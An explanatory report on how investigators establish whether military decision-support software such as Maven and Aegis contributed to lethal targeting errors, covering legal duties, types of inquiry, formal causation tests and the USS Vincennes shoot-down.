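# How investigators establish whether decision-support AI contributed to a lethal error

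## What decision-support systems do, and who investigates when the wrong people are killed

A military decision-support system is software that gathers, classifies, ranks or recommends, while a person decides whether to act. Air-defence crews have used such systems for decades to sort the aircraft on their radar screens, and intelligence staffs now use them to find and list targets on the ground. When a strike or shoot-down kills civilians or friendly troops by mistake, someone usually investigates. The investigators may be from the military itself, a court, a safety board or the United Nations, or they may be outsiders with satellite images. If software helped to choose or classify the target, investigators also have to work out how much of the error came from the software and how much from the people using it.

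Much of the published record on whether decision-support systems contributed to lethal errors concerns older systems that followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. Examples include the systems aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and those in the Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003. The causal question is the same for newer systems, and governments published far more about those older cases than about the software behind recent strikes in Gaza and Iran.

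### From database entry to strike

Suppose analysts believe that a walled compound is an air-defence command post. It starts as a record in an intelligence database, with coordinates, a description, images and the date of its last review. During planning, an analyst nominates the compound, which means proposing it for attack with a file of supporting evidence. In the next step, target validation, someone checks that the compound is what the file describes and that the force may lawfully attack it, and compares it with the no-strike list, the military's database of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to people nearby. A commander approves the strike, often with a lawyer's advice, and a crew carries it out. Analysts then study new images to judge the damage and decide whether to attack again.

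Software can assist at any of these steps. An object detector marks vehicles or launchers in drone video, and a fusion program puts radar, imagery and intercepted communications on one map. Other programs rank the nominations, summarise the file for an officer, or pair the target with an aircraft and a munition. The Maven Smart System, the US military's data-fusion and targeting platform, built by Palantir, does most of these tasks. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can use it to list targets by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders) and rank them by strategic importance. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike, proposes attack routes and munitions, and turns damage reports into new target lists within minutes. Part of that account comes from a talk that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer,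 gave at Palantir's own conference, so that part reflects the views of the system's backers.

An error at an early step can pass through all the later ones. If the compound became a clinic eight years ago but the record still lists it as a command post, the ranking program will give it the priority of a command post and the pairing program will choose a suitable bomb. Every program will have worked as designed, but the strike will hit a clinic. A later step can also introduce the error, for example when the record is right but a summary leaves out the clinic. So an inquiry has to find where the error entered, and then where a person or a program could have caught it.

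In air defence, the sequence takes minutes or seconds. A radar picks up an object and the system opens a track, a running record of the object's position, height and speed. The system or an operator then labels the track friendly, hostile or unknown. The crew has no file to read, and validation consists of whatever checks they have time for, such as radio warnings and identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft's transponder identifies it in reply to a challenge.

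### Rules, learned models and language models

Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, and Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, process tracks using rules that engineers wrote in advance. A rule might label as a missile any object whose speed, height and angle of descent fall within set limits. An investigator who has the program and the recorded inputs can work out exactly why the system applied that label.

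In machine learning, engineers show a model many labelled examples, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, so nobody writes the rule it follows. Klare recounts that Maven's predecessor began this way in 2017, when the Pentagon set out to use computer vision to sort drone footage and pick out possible militant hideouts. Such a model typically outputs a label with a confidence score. An investigator can run the same model on the same image to check whether it produces the same label, but can't read the reason for that label from the internal numbers.

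Language models, which produce text in answer to a request, make different kinds of errors. They may leave a caveat out of a summary or add a detail that was not in the file, and the same request can produce different wording the next time. To judge a model's part in an error, an investigator needs the exact request, the documents supplied with it and the text that came back. If the inquiry opens a year after a strike, the system may also be using a different model. Klare reports that Anthropic's Claude was added to Maven in late 2024, and that the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and brought in OpenAI and others.

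### How widely the US military uses Maven

A 2024 contract was to give Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A senior Pentagon official said about 50,000 people were using it by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (quoted in Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to every level of the service, and the Pentagon's contract with Palantir for the system has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

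In the first 96 hours of the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets, or about 20 an hour (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Harper reports that Stanley credited the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. These totals come from officials who were praising the system. They don't show how many targets Maven's software proposed and how many came from lists that analysts had drawn up long before the war and loaded into it.

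Not every user works on targets. The platform also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, and Terrill notes that Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application. The platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to a quotation in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Investigators may therefore find more of the evidence in one place, but they can infer almost nothing about causes from the statement that a unit "used Maven" for a strike, since it could mean a map display, a ranked list or a written summary.

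### The duties to verify and to investigate

The main treaty text on checking targets is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and neither civilian nor specially protected. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Article 52 adds that if there is doubt whether a school or a house is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds every state.

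Article 57 places its duty on people, so a commander cannot hand it over to a program. It requires only what is feasible, which depends on the time and information available. A planner with one target a week can order a new satellite image. It is much less clear whether a planner with hundreds a day must do the same, and the software is part of the reason for that pace.

The duty to investigate is less clearly defined. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for and prosecute people who commit grave breaches, and Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to suppress and report breaches. Neither explains how to examine a strike. The ICRC's *Guidelines on investigating violations of IHL* (international humanitarian law) were written to fill that gap. The Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute for humanitarian and human rights law, began the project in 2014, the ICRC joined in 2017, and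 they published the guidelines together in 2019. The 16 guidelines cover the first recording of information, the choice of which incidents need investigation, and the structure and procedure of the investigating body. They advise states but are not binding in themselves.

### Who investigates

The same deaths may lead to several inquiries, each meant to answer a different question. The inquiries also differ in their standard of proof, which is how sure investigators must be before they state a finding. The table shows the usual pattern, using the US forms of the military inquiries.

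| Inquiry | Its question | Access to machine data | Standard of proof | Does it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command investigation | What happened, and did anyone break orders or the law? | Whatever the command can order its units to hand over | More likely than not | If the command chooses, often with redactions |
| Safety investigation | How can the service prevent a repeat? | Broad, with help from the office that manages the system | Investigators' judgement of the causes | Raw data often; analysis almost never |
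| Accident board | What can the service tell families and the public about the cause? | Evidence outside the safety privilege, including recorder data | More likely than not | Usually |
| Civilian harm assessment | Did the operation harm civilians? | Strike data and military reports | More likely than not | Often only the result |
| Inspector general | Did the department follow its own rules? | Wide legal right to the department's records | Enough evidence to support an audit finding; more likely than not for misconduct | Usually, with redactions |
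| Criminal case | Did this person commit this offence? | By court order, subject to claims of secrecy | Beyond reasonable doubt | Judgment usually public |
| UN fact-finding mission | Did a state or armed group violate international law? | None unless the state cooperates | Reasonable grounds to believe | Yes |
| Journalists and NGOs | Varies: often what was hit, by whose weapon | Leaks | Their own editorial rules | Yes |

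The split between safety and legal investigations matters most for evidence about machines. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) limits safety investigations to one purpose, preventing mishaps. Investigators may promise a witness confidentiality if they need to, including in friendly-fire cases and mishaps with complex systems. Nobody may use the privileged material for discipline or to decide liability, and the department withholds it from freedom-of-information requests. A legal investigation, which is required for every friendly-fire incident, runs separately with different staff and collects evidence for litigation, discipline and public disclosure.

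The same instruction requires safety reports on the two most serious classes of mishap to include, when a system is involved, an analysis of the contributing hazards by the office that manages the system. The reports must also recommend equipment changes, especially ones that reduce human error. The safety board must therefore examine how the system and its users together contributed to the mishap, and its conclusions are the ones that stay sealed. Contractors can see parts of the privileged analysis under a nondisclosure agreement, but the public generally cannot see it for at least 30 years. The privilege does not cover animations made purely from raw flight-recorder data, which the department can release after a security review.

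An accident board can fill some of the gap, since it exists largely to give outsiders an account of what happened. The U.S. Air Force instruction on these boards covers the release of information to next of kin, Congress and the media. But the instruction applies to aerospace and ground accidents, and a bomb that lands where the crew aimed it is not clearly an accident of either kind.

The Department of Defense has a separate procedure for civilian deaths. Its Instruction 3000.17 (2023) provides for civilian harm assessments and for fuller investigations that a commander can order. An assessment determines whether it is more likely than not that civilians were harmed. NTD's *Pentagon Publishes New Guidance to Limit Civilian War Casualties* quotes this standard from the instruction. An assessment can determine this without establishing why the harm occurred. For the fuller investigations,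 the instruction calls for guidance with a minimum set of questions and a list of sources to consider. The examples it gives are non-US sources, open-source information, interviews and site visits. Software records are not among them, though the list is open-ended.

It is unclear how much of this system still operates. The Inspector General of the Department of War (DoW), as the Pentagon now calls itself, found that the department had lost or reassigned many of the staff who worked on civilian harm (DoW Inspector General, 2026). As a result, the department may not comply with Instruction 3000.17, a policy that federal law requires. Even earlier, some in the department treated studying harm after a strike as secondary to preventing it, according to the independent assessment *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*.

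Outside bodies have the opposite strengths. The UN Security Council, General Assembly, Human Rights Council and senior UN officials can all set up fact-finding missions. UN guidance tasks these missions with gathering and verifying information, creating a historical record and laying the groundwork for later investigations. Like journalists and NGOs, they publish their findings. They can often establish what hit a building and what the building was from images, weapon fragments and witnesses. But they can't find out what the targeting software displayed before the strike unless an insider talks or leaks the information.

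### How a legal inquiry can end without reaching the software

Suppose the compound in the example was a clinic by the time of the strike, and a prosecutor asks whether the attack was a war crime. The crime requires a wilful attack on civilians or an indiscriminate one, as Marta Bo explains in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), a legal commentary on a US strike that killed at least 175 people. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, although a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. The prosecutor therefore studies what the officers knew and believed. If they sincerely believed the clinic was a command post and did not knowingly risk being wrong, the case will probably end there, without anyone having to ask how the false entry reached their screens.

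A military lawyer might instead ask about precautions and discover that nobody had looked at a recent image. That is enough for a finding against the people responsible, and again no one has to examine the software's records. Neither investigator has hidden anything, since the law places its duties on people and each investigator answered the question they were given. But others may misread the resulting phrase, "human error", as a finding that the software played no part, when no one examined whether it did.

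Bo argues that if planners fed a targeting platform outdated data, their failure to configure it properly would itself violate the duty to take feasible precautions. Planners choose which datasets such a platform draws on, and these platforms can flag old data and prompt a further check. Bo's argument seems right as a reading of Article 57, but to use it an investigator must know which datasets the planners had selected and what warnings, if any, appeared on the screen. The same Asser Institute commentary warns that secrecy and limited access already make targeting errors hard to investigate, and that AI systems whose workings are hard to explain or trace could make them harder still to investigate.

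## Tests for saying that software contributed to a death

When investigators do examine the software, they still need a way to decide whether it contributed to the deaths. Lawyers, computer scientists, statisticians and safety engineers have developed different tests, which can give different results for the same strike.

In an invented case, a five-year-old database entry lists a building as a barracks, but the building is now a clinic. Targeting software ranks it 14th of 900 possible targets. An analyst reviews the file for 40 seconds and endorses the target, and a commander approves the strike, neither of them knowing about the clinic.

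### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause of the deaths if they would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury lawsuits. The old entry easily passes, because if the database had said "clinic", the software would not have ranked the building and the analyst would not have endorsed it.

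Whether the ranking is a but-for cause depends on how the commander decides. Suppose he approves only targets that have both a rank in the top 50 and an analyst's endorsement. The strike then requires both, so each is a but-for cause. Now suppose he approves any target that has either one. The analyst was reading the same old record and would have endorsed the building at any rank, so the strike would still happen if only the ranking or only the endorsement were removed. By the but-for test neither contributed, although nothing else brought the building to the commander's attention. The software company could truthfully say that its product made no difference, and the analyst could say the same about herself.

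Investigators also have to decide what to compare a factor with. Suppose an analyst spent 40 seconds reviewing a file, and the commander ordered the strike based only on the software's ranking. If nobody had reviewed the file, the commander would still have ordered the strike, so by that comparison her review made no difference. But if she had taken ten minutes and opened last month's satellite image, she might have seen ambulances outside and stopped the strike. For the software, an inquiry can similarly compare the ranking with no ranking at all, or with a ranking that flagged every record more than three years old.

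Halpern discusses a pollution case with the same difficulty. One company releases 15 units of effluent, another releases 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the larger polluter could only have released everything or nothing, the smaller one's 13 units made no difference. If the larger polluter could have released 4 units, the smaller one's 13 would then have determined whether injury occurred, and Halpern's definition counts them as a cause. The test for targeting software likewise depends on which settings the software had. If it had an age warning that someone had switched off, the comparison with a marked record is fair. If nobody had ever built such a warning, the inquiry has to look at the people who specified and bought the software.

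### Sufficient sets and causal models

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test for cases in which either of two factors would have been enough to cause the outcome. An investigator looks for a set of actual conditions that together were enough to cause the strike, then checks whether the set would still be enough without the factor in question. For the clinic, one such set contains the rank of 14, the commander's habit of signing anything in the top 50, and an available aircraft. Without the rank, the other conditions are not enough, so the ranking contributed. A different set, which includes the analyst's endorsement, shows that the analyst contributed too.

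The test's weak point is the word "sufficient". Halpern discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for Pamela's death, so Claire seems to count as a cause under the test. Wright answers that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that this condition doesn't make her death any more certain, and that it is hard to know where to stop adding conditions, such as that she had no immunity or that nobody gave her an antidote. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, answers part of the objection by writing causal laws as equations, which determine what is sufficient. He also requires the factor to make a difference in a counterfactual scenario.

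Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl also start from equations. For the clinic, each variable is 1 if its event happened and 0 if it did not: D is the database entry saying "barracks", R is a rank in the top 50, A is the analyst's endorsement and S is the strike. R and A both copy D, since the software and the analyst relied on the same record. S = min(R, A) if the commander needs both, and S = max(R, A) if either is enough.

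Roughly, a factor is an "actual cause" under their definition if it and the outcome both occurred and an investigator can fix some of the other variables so that the outcome depends on the factor. In the version where either is enough, the investigator can fix A at 0. There is then a strike if R is 1 and no strike if R is 0, so the ranking is an actual cause. The same reasoning works for the endorsement. Two further rules narrow the definition. When the factor has its real value, the outcome must still occur even if the steps in between are also held at their real values. A cause also can't include unnecessary parts, so "the ranking and a sneeze" does not qualify.

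The rule about intermediate steps matters when one route to a strike takes effect before another can. Suppose time stamps show that the commander signed straight from the ranked list at 09:12 and that the endorsement reached him at 09:20. The endorsement would have been enough to bring about the strike, but it arrived too late. An investigator can make the strike depend on the endorsement only by imagining that there was no ranking. But the commander had not read the endorsement when he signed, and if the investigator holds that fact fixed while removing the ranking, there is no strike even with the endorsement. The ranking is therefore a cause and the endorsement is not. Without the time stamps, the investigator could not have included that step in the model, and both would have counted as causes.

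Halpern stresses that causes are always relative to a model. He sees this as an advantage because it focuses the argument on whether the model describes the world well. If a model of someone's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, smoking can't be a cause in that model. Likewise, an inquiry that leaves the software out of its model can't find that the software contributed, so its finding of "human error" doesn't clear the software.

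### Degrees of responsibility and blame

These tests all give a yes or no answer, but Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a degree of responsibility. A factor that is not a cause has degree 0. A cause has degree 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. In a 6–5 vote, each of the winner's supporters has degree 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. In an 11–0 vote, five other supporters must switch before any single vote is decisive, so each supporter has degree 1/6.

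| Factor in the clinic strike | Commander needs rank and endorsement | Commander needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Old database entry | But-for cause, degree 1 | But-for cause, degree 1 |
| Rank of 14th | But-for cause, degree 1 | Not a but-for cause, but a cause under NESS and Halpern–Pearl, degree 1/2 |
| Analyst's endorsement | But-for cause, degree 1 | Not a but-for cause, but a cause under NESS and Halpern–Pearl, degree 1/2 |

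A degree of 1/2 for the ranking means that the strike had one backup, not that half the fault was the software's. The degrees don't have to add up to 1. They add up to 2 when the commander needs only one of the two, and to 11/6 for the eleven voters. Halpern admits that the definition is naive and mentions alternatives, such as 1/2^k or giving the variables different weights, but the person building the model would have to choose any weights.

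Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, because blame depends on what a person knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which one of them has the only rifle loaded with live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10, the responsibility he could expect to bear before firing. In the clinic case, suppose the commander thought that one "barracks" in 1,000 was really a protected building, although the database office had warned that the rate was one in ten for records this old. If his signature decides whether there is a strike, his degree of blame is 1/1,000 based on what he believed and 1/10 based on what he should have known. The definition does not specify which state of knowledge to use, and Halpern notes that legal theories differ on this.

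### Rates from many strikes

Suppose nobody can say what the analyst or the commander would have done without the ranking. Statistics from many other targets may help. Say that staff who use the software approve a protected building 3% of the time, and staff who work without it do so 2% of the time. (These rates are invented, though experiments can measure real ones.) The quantity of interest is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an error made with the aid would not have happened without it. Under certain assumptions it equals:

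(P(error with aid) − P(error without aid)) / P(error with aid)

With 3% and 2%, the answer is one third.

Tian and Pearl (2013) set out the two assumptions in *Probabilities of Causation*. The first is no confounding, meaning that the aided and unaided groups are comparable. If staff use the software mainly on the busiest nights, part of the difference in error rates comes from the workload. The second is monotonicity, which here means that the aid never prevents an error that staff would have made without it. This is hard to accept, because militaries buy such tools partly to prevent errors.

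Without monotonicity, the assumption that the aid never prevents an error, the formula gives only a lower limit on the probability of necessity. For example, unaided staff might make 20 errors on 1,000 targets, and aided staff might make 30 on the same targets. If the aid never prevents an error, the 30 include the original 20, and the aid caused the other 10. If the aid instead prevented all 20 and caused 30 new ones, it caused every error that aided staff made. The error rates are the same in both cases, so the probability of necessity could be anything from one third to 1.

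*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) shows with a numerical example that more detail about the cases can narrow this range. In a version scaled down to suit targeting, half of all records are old and half are recent. On old records, the error rate is 4% with the aid and 1% without it. On recent records, it is 1% with the aid and 8% without it. Overall, the aid cuts errors from 4.5% to 2.5%, so its makers could fairly say that it saves lives. It can still be the likely cause of a particular error, because at least 60% of the errors made with it would not have happened without it, and at least 75% of those on old records, like the one for the clinic.

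Confounding can mislead just as badly. Tian and Pearl invent a drug trial in which 16 of every 1,000 patients assigned the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who are not, so the formula gives only 0.125. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users, because terminally ill patients avoid the drug. Together, these figures imply that every patient who chose the drug and died would have lived without it, so the true value is 1. An experiment that orders officers to use a ranking tool could be just as misleading about officers who decide for themselves when to rely on it.

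Some US courts have asked plaintiffs to show that an exposure at least doubled their risk. If there is no confounding, a doubled risk implies a probability of necessity of at least one half, which fits the "more likely than not" standard. An aid that raises the error rate from 2% to 3% would fail this test, even if it accounted for one in three errors. And because the increase in risk gives only a lower limit on the probability of necessity, the aid might more likely than not have caused an error even though the risk has not doubled.

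Outsiders often also don't know whether anyone used the software on the target. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) handles this by multiplying the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure took place, given that the harm occurred. If investigators think it 60% likely that staff used the ranking, a one-third probability of causation falls to one fifth.

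The one-third figure is a rate for a class of cases, but in the clinic strike the ranking either made the difference or did not. A log showing that the commander signed straight from the list would be better evidence of its role in that strike than any rate.

### Measuring the human share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure the human's contribution rather than the software's. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin toss. The human share is H(Z|Y)/H(Z), where Z is the action taken and Y is the machine's output. This is the uncertainty about the action that remains once one knows the machine's output, divided by the total uncertainty about the action.

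Suppose the software ranks half of all targets high, and the analyst approves 90% of those and 10% of the rest. She approves half of all targets overall, so H(Z), the uncertainty in her decisions, is one bit. Once the rank is known, 0.47 bits remain, so her share of the responsibility is 47%. If she follows the ranking 99% of the time, her share falls to 8%. In Douer and Meyer's model, which assumes a rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is, the human share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from everything else. This would be true even if a human had to approve every strike. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on people aided by classification systems. Once the researchers allowed for some systematic biases, the model helped to predict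 both what people did and how responsible they felt.

The measure has a serious flaw in the clinic case. Douer and Meyer assumed in their weapons example that the human and the machine observe different, uncorrelated features of the target, but the analyst and the software relied on the same database entry. Her approvals might therefore match the ranking closely even if she never looked at it, and the formula would still give her a share close to zero. An analyst who tossed a coin for every target would get a share of 100%. The measure shows how well the machine's output predicts the decision, but investigators need other evidence to show that the output influenced the decision or that the human's contribution was any good.

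The entropy-based measure also can't be computed for a single event, because entropy needs a distribution over many. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore offers two other measures for a single past decision. The first compares three estimates of what the object is, based on the machine's output alone, the human's own observations alone, and the correct combination of both. The closer the combined estimate is to the human's own, the larger the human's share of responsibility. The second measures how reasonable the choice was by comparing the expected value of the action taken with that of the best available action.

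In one worked example, a warning system reports a threat, and its known accuracy implies a 72% chance that the threat is real. The operator's own observation implies a 1% chance. The correct combined probability is 8%. The operator ignores the warning, and the threat turns out to be real. By the measures, the human share of the information is 79%, and the decision was entirely reasonable despite the bad outcome.

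If the clinic's analyst looked only at what the software displayed, her own observations added nothing and her share is zero. That share describes the information she used, not whether she should have looked for more in those 40 seconds, which may be the question that matters most to an inquiry.

### Accident analysis and the Black Hawk shoot-down

Safety investigators, whose task is prevention, mostly work without these formulas and look for every weakness that someone could fix. The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. In the clinic case, the old entry passed through every layer: the database review, the no-strike list, the analyst and the commander.

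The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns Reason's idea into a checklist with four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, supervision and the wider organisation. An investigator might list the 40-second review as an unsafe act, the queue of 900 targets and the screen layout as preconditions, the failure to adjust the workload as poor supervision, and a cut in database staff as an organisational influence. The levels help investigators look beyond the last person involved. But the scheme classifies human failures, so software tends to appear only as part of the conditions behind someone's mistake.

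Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued that this way of thinking no longer suits complex systems. In the paper introducing her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), she wrote that the most effective models go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including social and organisational ones. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control. People and machines at each level are supposed to keep the system within safe limits, and each acts on some model of the situation. Leveson's procedure for applying STAMP after an accident is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). Investigators work out what each person or program was supposed to prevent, what information it had, and why its action made sense at the time. In the clinic case, they would examine the program as part of the control structure, just as they would the analyst.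 They would find that nobody had a way to tell the database office about the change of use, and that the age of the record never reached the commander.

A real shoot-down shows why such methods are attractive. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, the pilots were experienced, and a radar aircraft was there to control the airspace. The fighter pilots tried to identify the helicopters electronically, but the Black Hawks were using an IFF code meant for flights outside the no-fly zone. After a visual pass, the pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters.

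The Air Force's accident board concentrated on command and control problems, according to the congressional audit office's review, GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). An Air Combat Command official cited in a blog post, lemonodor's *Dysfunction* (2003), said investigators identified more than 130 mistakes. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998) records that a court martial acquitted the one officer it tried, and that ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling. Snook's *Friendly Fire* observes that almost two years of investigation with virtually unlimited resources produced no culprit and no smoking gun.

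Many of those mistakes would probably pass the but-for test. If the helicopters had used the right code, or the radar crew had warned the fighters, 26 people might have lived. The test is little help in choosing what to fix when so many mistakes pass it. Leveson, Allen and Storey therefore used the case to try out STAMP in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, looking for inadequate control at each level of the organisation.

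STAMP does not measure how much the machine and the people each contributed. It also gives no rule for where to stop, since every weak control can be explained further by budgets, training or politics. Investigators can still use accident analysis with the formal tests. They have to discover which controls existed and how they interacted before they can write S = min(R, A) with any confidence.

### Blaming the analyst or blaming the software

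After a strike like the one on the clinic, the analyst is the easiest person to blame, because she had the file open and 40 seconds sounds careless. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, and the human operator nearest to an automated system may likewise absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers. Douer and Meyer cite the idea in their 2018 paper and describe how an organisation can assign someone full formal responsibility for results that the person barely influences. Reviewing 900 files at 40 seconds each takes ten hours, so if a supervisor gave the analyst the whole list for one shift, the supervisor had in effect decided how long she would spend on the clinic.

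The opposite mistake is to blame the software instead of the institution, as a defence ministry would if it announced that an "AI error" led to the strike. The site was listed as a barracks, and the program ranked it appropriately for one. Officials left the entry unreviewed for five years, set the pace of work and accepted a display with no warning about old records. Calling the result a software error would treat their decisions as a technical fault for a contractor to repair.

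Crootof (2026), a law professor, argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that whether AI was part of the targeting process is the wrong question to ask about such deaths. She points to US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021 in which operators read ambiguous information as confirmation that their targets were legitimate. She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. She blames a badly designed process for choosing targets and the Pentagon's decision to scrap the policies and staff meant to improve it. She writes that AI can multiply old errors, add new ones and encourage users to defer to it, but she thinks that careful design could reduce most of these problems and that a debate about the technology would let the Pentagon avoid that work.

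Knowing only that AI was involved is of little use to an inquiry, but nobody can judge the design of a process without knowing what the software in it did. The same deaths and the same old database entry can call for different remedies. If the clinic's file displayed no date, the screen needs changing. If it displayed a clear warning and the analyst dismissed it after 200 false alarms, a bigger warning would be useless, and someone should reduce the false alarms or the workload. If the commander intended to strike all 900 targets anyway, the ranking affected only the order, and the money should go into checking the database. Only evidence about the software and its users can show which remedy is right.

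Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, come close to this reply. They agree with Crootof that it is too narrow to ask only whether an AI system made a mistake. They worry that such systems carry outdated intelligence into operations faster than people can check it, and make it harder to trace what information was available and how someone reached a judgement. This is a causal claim, so it needs its own but-for test of whether a slower process would have caught the error. For the clinic, an inquiry could compare how often analysts rejected targets when they had ten minutes for each file and when they had 40 seconds. If they rejected no more of the old records with ten minutes, speed was probably not the problem.

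## Machine recordings against the crew's memory: the USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The crew believed they had fired at an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship, but the data tapes from the ship's Aegis system showed a climbing airliner.

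The main source is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. Two days after the shoot-down, a courier took the ship's tapes to a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, where engineers copied everything except less than 1% of one non-critical tape. From the copies they worked out the aircraft's position, height, speed and transponder replies, and which buttons most of the operators had pressed. They could tell, for instance, that one missile operator asked more than 20 times for a guidance radar while the officer who had to authorise it failed to complete the sequence.

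### The seven minutes before the missiles hit

The ship's radar picked up the airliner at 06:47 GMT, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet above the runway. It was leaving 27 minutes late from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. An operator labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy", as a standing order required for every track that started in Iran. The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats since 06:43.

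The crew began issuing radio warnings at 06:49. About a minute later, the identification supervisor announced that the aircraft was sending a military transponder code linked to Iranian F-14s, and another operator labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen. One of the ship's two main guns then jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell across the control room.

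At 06:51 the crew told the regional commander that they would fire on an F-14 when it reached 20 miles unless it turned away. He agreed but told them to warn it first. An officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show that he had heard. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and the first missile hit at 06:54:43.

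| | Aegis tapes | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III (civil and military), code 6760, throughout | Mode II (military), code 1100, seen briefly; several also remembered Mode III, code 6675 |
| Height at about 20 miles | About 10,000 feet | 9,000 to 10,500 feet; two operators remembered it falling |
| Height at about 15 miles | 11,000 feet | From 11,000 feet down to 7,700 |
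| Height at missile launch | 12,950 feet | Mostly 7,000 to 8,000 feet |
| Climb or descent | Climbing from take-off until the missile hit | Descending in the last minute or so |
| Speed near launch | About 380 knots | 445 to 450 knots |
| Path | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles off the centre line | Veering into an attack |

There are good reasons to believe the left-hand column. The ship's radar and the airliner's transponder separately showed the height rising steadily. Witnesses on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also described a climbing aircraft with a civil code, but no other ship had data tapes to compare.

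The ship's recorded radio warnings also agree with the tapes. Operators gave the aircraft's height as 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 at 06:51, and 9,000 and then 10,000 at 06:52. People in the control room were reading out increasing altitudes less than two minutes before their colleagues reported a dive.

Without the tapes, the crew's version might have remained the official account. The ship's written report that afternoon repeated that the plane was an F-14, was transmitting a military code and had descended through 7,800 feet. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the public much the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared his account with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, and he was wrong on all three points.

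### How the crew could have seen a diving fighter

Fogarty gives the best-supported explanation for the F-14 label. The identification supervisor had a separate unit for sending IFF challenges and reading the replies. It accepted replies only from around a chosen distance, the range gate. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the gate didn't follow the aircraft and stayed near the airport unless he moved it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered in Mode II, and the reply would have appeared on his unit as if the airliner had sent it. A layer of air over the sea was carrying radio signals unusually far, which made this more likely.

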